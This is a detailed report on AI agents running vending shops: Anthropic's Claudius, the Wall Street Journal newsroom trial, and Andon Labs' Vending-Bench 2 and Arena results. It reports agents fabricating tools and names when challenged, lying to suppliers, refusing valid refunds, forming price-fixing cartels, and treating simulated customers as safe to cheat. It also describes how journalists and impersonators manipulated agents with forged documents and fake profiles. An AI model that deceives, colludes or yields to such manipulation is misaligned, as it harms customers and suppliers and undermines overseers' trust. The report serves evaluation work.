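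The case shows that Sonnet 4, a newer model, could still make the same kind of error, with far larger sums. It does not show that Sonnet 4 typically ran shops as badly as Sonnet 3.7, because Andon Labs picked the case for being striking and it came from a different trial.

### What people caught, and what they could not

Staff checks stopped several other mistakes before they cost anything. Someone created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent's software showed it only users' names, so it had no reliable way to tell the two apart. Andon Labs called this a scaffolding failure that was fairly easy to prevent. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase. A reviewer also blocked an agent's email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license it new algorithms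 for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million to spend.

Made-up claims were harder to catch. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When Axel Backlund doubted this, it gave him the program's name and a list of its inputs. It did not admit that the program did not exist, even when he warned that Andon Labs might shut the agent down. Another agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team. It wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names and should not fabricate real ones, but then chose four names anyway. In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found, an agent made something up to satisfy the person asking.

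Andon Labs also saw agents become erratic, mostly when they talked to one another. In one office, two agents ran the shop under a third, another Claude Sonnet 4 agent, that acted as chief executive. Customers wanted refunds, which only staff could issue. When the staff did not reply for some time, the chief executive filled its reasoning with capital letters and announcements of a "nuclear payment" apocalypse. It had no sensible way to wait for the staff, and it also wrote large numbers of useless notes and tasks.

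Some of these findings bear on Anthropic's proposed remedies. Agents commonly gave discounts even when their instructions told them not to, so firmer wording was not enough by itself. But when staff or friendly customers reminded an agent that it was supposed to make a profit and asked it to consider whether its plans were feasible, it often got back on track. Andon Labs already sent each agent a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions, though mainly to monitor its reasoning. The agents behind the Happy Hour orders and the MacBook deal were getting these messages, and a person still had to stop them.

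## The second phase of the shop, late 2025

Anthropic kept Claudius running the shop after the losses of spring 2025, but replaced its model twice and rebuilt most of its scaffolding. On 18 December 2025, the company reported that weeks with a loss had become rare. But customers could still trick Claudius into giving away goods, as Wall Street Journal journalists showed at around the same time.

### What Anthropic changed

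Anthropic did not date most of the changes, so the table starts with the model and works outwards to the shop's surroundings.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Customer records | Claudius's own notes | Customer relationship management (CRM) software |
| Purchase costs | Not always visible | Always visible in the stock list |
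| Research | Web search | Better web search and a browser |
| Payment | Venmo | Payment links added |
| Quotes | No required check | Price and delivery check before quoting |
| Agents | Claudius alone | Claudius, a manager and a merchandise agent |
| Sites | One fridge in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, plus New York and London |

Anthropic did not train either of the newer models to run a shop, and it added no new defences against manipulation, such as a classifier (a separate program that screens messages for attempts to trick the model). If Claudius became harder to fool, the cause had to be the newer models, their instructions, the manager or the customers.

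Several of the tools addressed specific failures from the spring. CRM software kept records of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, which Claudius could still use after a conversation had dropped out of its context window. The stock list included purchase costs, so Claudius could see when its staff discount would push a price below cost. Payment links let it collect the money before it ordered, so a customer who requested an unusual item could not back out and leave the shop with it. Claudius could also set itself reminders and create feedback forms.

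Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay on the websites it browsed, so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything.

A new instruction required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately.

The manager, Seymour Cash, was another Claude agent, with the title of chief executive. Anthropic hoped it would pressure Claudius to perform and stop it handing out discounts and free items. Seymour Cash used a tool to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, the manager demanded to approve every financial decision and banned margins below 50 per cent, so a can costing $1 had to sell for at least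 $2. Seymour Cash was probably in place by August 2025, when Andon Labs described a shop in which a Claude Sonnet 4 agent acted as chief executive over two other agents. If so, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 while Seymour Cash was in charge.

The third agent, Clothius, handled custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius had tools for placing an image on an object and ordering the result.

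### Profits that appear only in a chart

Anthropic published the shop's weekly profit margins only as a chart, and the text gives no total for sales or profit. According to the caption, weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The chart also marks when Claudius received its CRM software and when the second San Francisco machine, the New York shop and the London shop opened.

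The markers show the order of events but not which change raised the margin, because each new shop brought new customers while Anthropic was also changing models, tools and instructions. Anthropic writes only that the changes "seem to have stabilized and, eventually, improved" the business.

In a video about the project, a speaker said the shop had made "a modest amount of money" over the second part of the experiment (transcript in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*). The Decoder called the shop profitable, as did Observer in May 2026, but neither gave a figure. Anthropic also admitted, in a joke about the shop's expansion abroad, that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The company does not say whether its margins include the labour of the people who stocked the machines or the cost of running the models. If they don't, then in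 a profitable week the shop sold its goods for more than it had paid for them.

The closest Anthropic's text comes to reporting sales is a message in which Seymour Cash, the manager agent, congratulated Claudius on taking $408.75 in a day, about twice the target. Seymour Cash put sales so far at $2,649.20, against a goal of $15,000 for the third quarter. The goal was ambitious, since all seven of Andon Labs' machines together had taken a little over $14,000 by the end of August. Seymour Cash, which Anthropic had brought in to oversee the money, also miscalculated the amount remaining as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80, though the error of about $64 did no harm.

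### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour Cash arrived, the shop gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop may not have saved anything, because it lost an item's full price on a refund or credit but only part of it on a discount.

Anthropic published the proportions by which discounts and refunds changed but not the numbers behind them, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the shop lost more or less revenue to them overall. For example, a shop that sells everything for $10 and each month gives 50 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds loses $200 in revenue. If discounts fall to 10 and refunds triple to 30, it loses $320. But if the shop had started with only two refunds a month and these tripled to six, its loss would have fallen from $120 to $80. Some of the extra refunds may also have come from extra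 sales as the shop grew.

Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or nearly nine in ten of all requests. This is a weak check, although the manager may also have deterred Claudius from asking for deals it expected to be refused, which these figures would not include.

The manager may not have caused the fall in discounts. Anthropic says that better instructions to Claudius also helped to stop unwise discounts, and that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Nobody ran the shop with the same customers and no manager for comparison, so the 80 per cent fall reflects everything that changed around that time.

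### Why Anthropic credits procedures and doubts the manager

Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes. The checks raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic. The company compares them to the checklists of a large organisation, which preserve the lessons of earlier mistakes so that employees don't have to remember them.

The checks probably worked because they made the agent look up the cost before naming a price. With the tungsten cubes, Claudius had named a price before it knew the cost, so it had to either break its promise or take the loss. An agent that looks up the cost first doesn't need to be any firmer with customers, because it has not yet promised them anything. The evidence that the checks helped is Anthropic's own judgement, as the company did not report testing the agent without them. It says the research tools introduced with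 the checks also helped a lot, and the newer models may simply have been better at following a procedure.

Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of its manager, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash and the shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Checking a supplier's price gave Claudius new information, but asking Seymour Cash mostly gave it a second opinion from a very similar agent. A speaker in Anthropic's video also thought the two were too similar. *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of the founders' Latent Space interview, reports Petersson's explanation that the agents remain helpful assistants underneath, however strongly their instructions tell them otherwise.

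The two agents also distracted each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that they had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour Cash celebrated nearly 13 hours of work and a business spanning four continents, although the shop operated in only three cities on two continents. Anthropic compares this to the "spiritual bliss" state described in its published safety testing of Claude 4. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the all-night chats. Anthropic concludes that this manager was badly calibrated, not that a business run by agents needs no manager.

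Clothius was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of its products made a decent profit. The most popular was an Anthropic-branded stress ball, while hats with the shop's own name, Vendings and Stuff, sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not explain. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself, so part of the gain came from equipment that people bought and operated. The choice of goods may also have helped, since staff could get free cola from the fridge next door but nobody else was selling them Anthropic stress balls.

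### Mistakes that people caught

Honest customers now got realistic prices, but Claudius and its manager still had poor judgement about unusual requests. A product engineer asked for a contract that would fix the price of a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the engineer the difference if the price was higher, or receive it if the price was lower. The shop would sell no onions and earn no fee, so it was betting on the price. At $0.80, the top of the range the manager had found, it would have lost $60. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash called off the deal.

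When an employee reported that people were stealing from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and $10 was well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the plan after another employee objected.

The vote on the manager's name also went wrong. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, but *The Real-World AI Frontier* reports that the new chief executive resigned the next day. In August 2025, The Cognitive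 Revolution described what may be the same vote, in which someone claimed to be voting on behalf of 164,000 Apple employees.

None of these episodes cost the shop much, but a person had to correct each one. Anthropic writes that the agents still needed a lot of human support, to stock the shelves and to get them out of awkward situations with customers. It also thanks two employees for sales advice.

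### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic lent a vending machine to the Wall Street Journal to see how Claudius would cope with hostile customers in a place the company did not control. Anthropic says the newspaper's reporters tried the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the experiment, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025).

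Wilkins retells the Journal's story in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. The newsroom's agent, Claudius Sennet, started with $1,000 and was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It took requests on Slack and set the prices. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

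Claudius at first told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It gave in more easily after the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took 140 messages to persuade it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything was free. Another journalist then convinced it that charging for goods at any time was against the newspaper's policy, and prices fell to zero. Others talked it into ordering wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. Claudius bought the console for "marketing purposes", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit did not work as described.

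Seymour Cash then stopped the free offer. Long responded with forged documents in which the board suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales. Wilkins writes that Seymour Cash resisted at first and then gave in, while The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the documents without question. Claudius made everything free again, and the test ended after three weeks.

Accounts of the loss differ. Wilkins says the shop ended about $1,000 in debt, which would be a loss of about $2,000, given its opening balance. The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000, while Slashdot's headline, *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, suggests less. If the loss was $1,000, the newsroom shop lost about $330 a week, roughly eight times as fast as Claudius lost money in its first five weeks at Anthropic.

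It is hard to say whether the later set-up did better. Wilkins blames Anthropic's most advanced model, but if the reporters also tried the first phase's set-up with its original model, Sonnet 3.7 caused some of the damage. The Decoder writes that even adding a manager did not prevent the chaos, which suggests that the first giveaway happened before Seymour Cash arrived. In that case the later set-up did slightly better, because the manager ended a promotion that Claudius would have let run, and Long had to forge documents to get past it. Even so, the shop ended up with everything free. Neither account splits the loss between the two set-ups. Each set-up also had only one trial, and by the second the reporters had learned from the first how to get round the agent.

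Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous weaknesses, nonetheless called the result "enormous progress". That may be true of what the agents could do, such as finding and ordering almost anything a journalist asked for, but the shop's accounts don't show it.

### How far the gains depended on the customers

The newsroom test's results are consistent with a real improvement at Anthropic. The second phase mainly made the agents better at finding goods, pricing them above cost and completing sales. The journalists exploited the agents' willingness to believe what people told them, and Anthropic had added very little protection against this. Anthropic reported large gains in "good-faith business interactions" and a continuing weakness against people who were not acting in good faith.

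Good customers can't make up for bad ones in this kind of shop, though. If one customer in a hundred shoplifts, the owner loses perhaps one item in a hundred. But when one reporter persuaded Claudius to set its prices to zero, all 70 journalists in the channel could take what they liked. Even after weeks of healthy margins, one long conversation could have led to a similar result at Anthropic's shop.

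Anthropic's office was also better protected. Claudius could not pay for anything there without a person involved, while in the newsroom it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. Anthropic's staff had already tried most of the obvious tricks, and the company had rewritten the instructions in response. The newsroom was a harsher test than most offices would be, because the reporters were trying to break the shop and would get a better story if they did. Results in an ordinary workplace would probably fall somewhere between the two, though it is unclear where.

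One technical explanation, mentioned by The Decoder, is that very long chat histories overloaded the context window and Claudius lost track of its rules. This fits the case of the reporter who needed 140 messages. It explains the forged documents less well, because even an agent that remembered its instructions perfectly could not have checked whether the board had really met, whereas a human employee could phone a board member. Andon Labs had run into the same verification problem when someone copied an employee's Slack profile to order cheap MacBooks.

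In the later set-up, Claudius could always see what an item had cost, but nothing stopped it from charging zero. Checkout software that refused any price below cost could have prevented most of the giveaways, however persuasive the customers were. That limit would also have made the shop a poorer test of the model, which may be why Anthropic left it out.

The two phases partly support both predictions made after the first shop. Anthropic expected better tools and firmer instructions to stop the losses, and they mostly did among its own staff. AI Weirdness expected that a determined customer would always get the agent to abandon its instructions, and the Journal's reporters got it to do so more than once.

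### What has come out since

Anthropic does not appear to have published further results from the shop in 2026. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), an April survey of the company's business experiments, ends with a marketplace experiment rather than a third phase of the shop.

Andon Labs has been more enthusiastic. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Petersson as saying that after six months the machine was doing so well "that it started to become a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that people could do much better. He gave no figures. Six months after the shop opened would have been about September 2025, but in December Anthropic was still describing agents that needed a great deal of help.

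In the same article, Lichtenberg describes a newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which had to buy items for attendees at a Fortune magazine conference. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to supply firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and presented a request as official. Vendo rejected the request.

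This may not be an advance on the newsroom, where forged board documents had persuaded the agent to stop charging for snacks, a request that sounded harmless. Petersson's relief that it was not easy "to get illegal goods from AIs" suggests that the letter concerned something forbidden, and even the first Claudius had turned down orders for drugs. Lichtenberg does not report whether anyone tried a forgery like the newsroom's on Vendo.

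Vendo had more trouble with the ordinary work of filling orders. When dozens of requests came in together, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought that it hadn't bought. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson said the agent was very good with a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked it for a hundred things at once.

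## The harder vending simulation, November 2025 to now

Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, based on what Andon Labs learned from its real machines. Every model still starts from the same position and runs without human help, so differences in score come mainly from the models. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the best average score tripled from $5,478 to $16,484. However, several newer Claude models earned less than an older one.

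### What Andon Labs made harder

The agent still starts with $500 and has to find its own wholesalers, but some of them now try to cheat it. According to Andon Labs, they may quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then supply a worse one. Honest wholesalers also charge as much as they can, so an agent that accepts the first quote pays too much. Deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business, so the agent needs an alternative. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds.

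OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* repeats two of Andon Labs' examples. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier had closed. It also paid $2.40 a can for soda. Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 a can in one run in September 2026 and was already looking for a cheaper supplier, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

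Andon Labs also made some things easier. It gave agents better tools for notes and reminders, and it now tells them exactly how it will score them, whereas the first version had a message limit they did not know about. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the online summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, agents can see up to 69,000 tokens of their history, more than twice the limit in most of the original experiments, and the software trims anything beyond that.

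The fixed year also keeps idle agents from being mistaken for modest businesses. A year's fees total $730, more than the opening balance, so an agent that does nothing now goes bankrupt before the year ends.

Andon Labs ran each of the three models it tested in late September 2026 six times instead of the usual five. The scores below are ordinary averages, but the Andon Labs table can also show the geometric mean, which falls much further after one very bad run. For example, if four runs end with $10,000 and one with $100, the ordinary average is $8,020 and the geometric mean is about $3,980.

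### The record scores

The dates in this table show when each score was public, and the last column gives the range that Andon Labs publishes beside the average.

| Date | Model | Developer | Average final balance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | $5,478 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
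| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 | – |

The score for Gemini 4 Carbon comes second-hand from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The report's score for GPT-6 Astra matches Andon Labs' own figure to the cent, so the Carbon score is probably accurate too. Google announced Carbon on 28 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026).

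Some of the records may be due to chance. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but the range beside its average is more than eight times that amount. Whether that range is the spread between runs or the uncertainty of their average, another five runs of each model could easily have put Opus 4.7 ahead. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Astra by $970, which is also less than the range beside Astra's score. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Astra each beat the previous record by $2,500 or more, which is harder to attribute to chance.

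The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. In September 2026, a simulated year cost $810 in provider fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model that averaged $14,428. Subtracting these fees and the starting $500 leaves about $14,200 for Astra and about $13,800 for Sol, and shrinks the gap between them from nearly $1,100 to about $380. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $476 a run and earned much less than either.

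All these balances are far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in a year, as Epoch AI reports. Gemini 3 Pro's record was about 9 per cent of that figure, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is about 26 per cent. But Andon Labs wrote the rules that decide how much customers buy, and a person running the machine would have to work them out during the year. A real operator might therefore earn much less, and the models could be closer to human performance than the percentages suggest.

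### How the ranking changed between the two versions

Grok 4 averaged $4,694 in the first version of Vending-Bench, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $4,388. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4 averaged $1,999, while Gemini 3 Pro led with $5,478. The two models had not changed, so the reversal must be due to the different rules, apart from some luck.

The fixed year probably explains part of it, because Grok 4 no longer gets the extra selling days it had under the old message limit. Grok 4 also lost credit for unsold stock and faced suppliers that tried to cheat it. Gemini 3 Pro had been the steadiest of the leading models in the first version, and a full year of bad luck and bad suppliers suits a steady agent. Nobody has tested how much each change contributed.

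According to Andon Labs, the best models in Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a constant rate all year and find goods at good prices, either by bargaining or by looking for better suppliers. In the first version, even the stronger models slowed down after about 120 days.

### The Claude and GPT models one by one

Anthropic held the record from February to September 2026, but Claude scores have barely risen since the spring.

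| Claude model | Date of result | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Much lower than earlier Opus and Sonnet models |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Lower than Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 |

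Of the six models listed after Opus 4.7, only Opus 5 beat it, and by an amount well within the range of chance. The Fable models are a separate line from the Opus models, so Fable 5.1's low score is not strictly a step back from Opus 5. Fable 5.2 earned $4,206 more than Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 each earned less than the Opus model they replaced.

After GPT-5.1's poor showing, OpenAI's main models improved with every release. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged $5,940 and GPT-5.4 $6,144, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. In Andon Labs' table, GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. The gains grew from about $200 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to about $5,900 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper version, averaged $7,343, slightly less than the older GPT-5.5.

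xAI's models made the largest recovery. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, so it lost nearly all of its opening money, while Grok 4.5 reached $3,887, Grok 4.6 $9,047 and Grok 4.7 $10,537. Andon Labs calls this a steady climb. It was steady after Grok 4.3, but Grok 4 had already earned far more than Grok 4.3 did.

By late September 2026, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged $8,314 and $8,164, slightly more than Opus 4.6's record-setting score from February. Fable 5.2's $9,628 would have ranked about seventh then, even counting Gemini 4 Carbon. In mid-November it ranked twelfth, so about five more models had passed it in seven weeks.

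### Why Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7

Andon Labs was surprised by Opus 4.8's result, because the model made mistakes that it had previously seen in much weaker ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the two models' behaviour in detail:

- Opus 4.8 paid about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it sent more than $9,000 to a supplier that was selling it a "membership".
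- It bargained worse. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.
- It often left its machine mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its machine full.
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, including one called biz_state and another called BUSINESS_STATE.

The membership payment suggests that the model could still run the ordinary side of the business. It started with $500, so it must have earned most of the $9,000 it spent on the scam by selling drinks and snacks. It had made more than the February record before it lost the money.

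Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 first at "Max", its highest reasoning effort, and then at "High". The model earned much more at High, though still less than Opus 4.7. At Max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and shortened its history, a process called compaction, more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning filled the context window sooner, and that the agent forgot things because it had to compact its history more often.

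The arithmetic is plausible. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the text at High, then five times as much reasoning doubles the total, and the window fills twice as fast. Each compaction may lose a detail, such as which supplier never delivered. The duplicate notes also fit this explanation, since an agent whose history no longer mentions its biz_state file may well create another. But Andon Labs did not report a run at Max effort with a longer history, which would have tested the idea directly.

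Compaction cannot explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 at High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max, so their histories should have filled up at a similar rate, but Opus 4.7 still earned more. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between a full context window and an agent's collapse in the first Vending-Bench, but that evidence is weak here because the older agents simply lost their earliest messages and failed in different ways.

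Extra thinking may also have cost the agent money directly. According to the summary that gives the 69,000-token limit, the instructions also mention a price of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts this from the balance, every extra million tokens of reasoning lowers the score by $100, which is still much less than the loss from one $9,000 scam.

Another cause may be that Opus 4.8 was easier to manipulate. In safety testing, Anthropic found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent, including against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A supplier's false promise is not quite prompt injection, but both work only if the agent trusts an incoming message too much. Anthropic says that its safeguards close the gap in practice, but they are separate from the model, and nothing in Andon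 Labs' account suggests that they screened the suppliers' emails.

### Fable 5 and the models that suspected a test

Lower effort did not help Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model scored roughly the same at every effort setting and earned less than Opus 4.7 at all of them. If compaction had been the main problem for both models, Fable 5 should also have earned more when it thought less. The two models' regressions therefore probably had different causes, and Andon Labs does not identify the cause of Fable 5's.

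Fable 5 was unusually aware that it was in a simulation. In one run, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. By November 2026, according to 新智元, Fable 5.2 had gone further, recalling from Andon Labs' paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and when a customer complained, it assumed this was a test question.

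Fable 5.2's suspicion was partly right, because Andon Labs' public description says suppliers can cheat or close and customers can demand refunds. The suspicion still seems to have cost it money. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs said reluctance to take risks only partly explained the low score. Fable 5.2 also had trouble remembering things.

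Awareness of the test matters when comparing scores over time. Andon Labs published its paper in February 2025, so later models can learn about the test from their training data, which early ones could not. A model that remembers the sales formula could use it to set better prices, while one that distrusts everyone could trade worse. In the one clear case, Fable 5.2, awareness seems to have reduced earnings, but the model still earned far more than Fable 5.1, so the reduction can't have been very large.

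### Several agents at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. Each agent knows that its rivals are AIs but can't tell which models they are because it sees only human pseudonyms, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above the competition, wrote about "premium positioning", and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped.

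The newest Claude model finished behind a GPT model in each of these five rounds.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

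Balances from different rounds are not comparable because each balance depends on what the other agents charged. GPT-6 Sol may have earned more in September than GPT-5.6 Sol did in July because it was better, or because its rivals charged higher prices.

Doing well alone did not guarantee doing well against rivals either. In solo runs, Opus 4.7 scored about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 scored about $1,600 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both lost their lead in the Arena. The July Arena gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was only about $400 over six games, so they were roughly level.

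Some press reports confused the solo and Arena tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished the three-model contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. That was its solo score; its Arena score was about $7,000, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Opus 5 took part in price-fixing throughout the contest, so the wrong figure makes it look as though price-fixing won it the game.

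### Lies, refused refunds and price-fixing

Andon Labs instructs the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance and tells it that it will be judged on nothing else. Many of the models responded by lying. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the correct one was still in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often recall prices incorrectly.

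The most common lie is an invented price from a competitor. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. The model then told another wholesaler that it was paying $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its last distributor had charged the resulting prices "for months", although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. Opus 4.6 got a price cut of about 40 per cent by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

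Claude models also avoided paying refunds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them, and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to take off sale.

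In the Arena, some agents also agreed to fix prices. Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge $3 for bottled water, steered them towards expensive suppliers, and later denied having done so. Opus 4.8 joined fewer of these agreements and did not lie to suppliers, though in one game it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent under a deal with two rivals. Its successor, Fable 5, returned to much of the earlier behaviour. It started every price-fixing agreement in its five Arena games, and in Andon Labs' other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

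Agents often knew that price-fixing was wrong. Fable 5 called it "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that it could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up the products. TechFeed points out that this came to light five days after Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. The two findings come from different tests and don't necessarily contradict each other, but the Vending-Bench result shows how much the model's honesty depended on the situation.

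Price-fixing stopped in September 2026, but lying continued. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, though Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times. All three lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so.

### How much the misconduct added to the scores

Price-fixing cannot have raised the record scores, because the solo test has no rivals to fix prices with. It wasn't a reliable way to win the Arena either. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and came last. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games and only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

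Such agreements tend to break down because an agent can make more by undercutting the other. Suppose two machines sell a can that costs $1, and twenty customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both agents charge $3, each sells ten cans and makes $20. If one drops its price to $2.90, it sells all twenty and makes $38, while the other makes nothing. Opus 5 broke 11 of these agreements, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

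Lying to suppliers and refusing refunds could both have raised the solo scores. The false quote cut the price Opus 5.5 paid for soda from $1.35 to $1.00 a can. At that saving, an agent that sold fifteen sodas a day without changing its own price would gain about $1,900 over a year. Refusing 300 valid refund claims of $3 each would save another $900. By these rough figures, dishonesty could add a few thousand dollars to an agent's balance, about as much as the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

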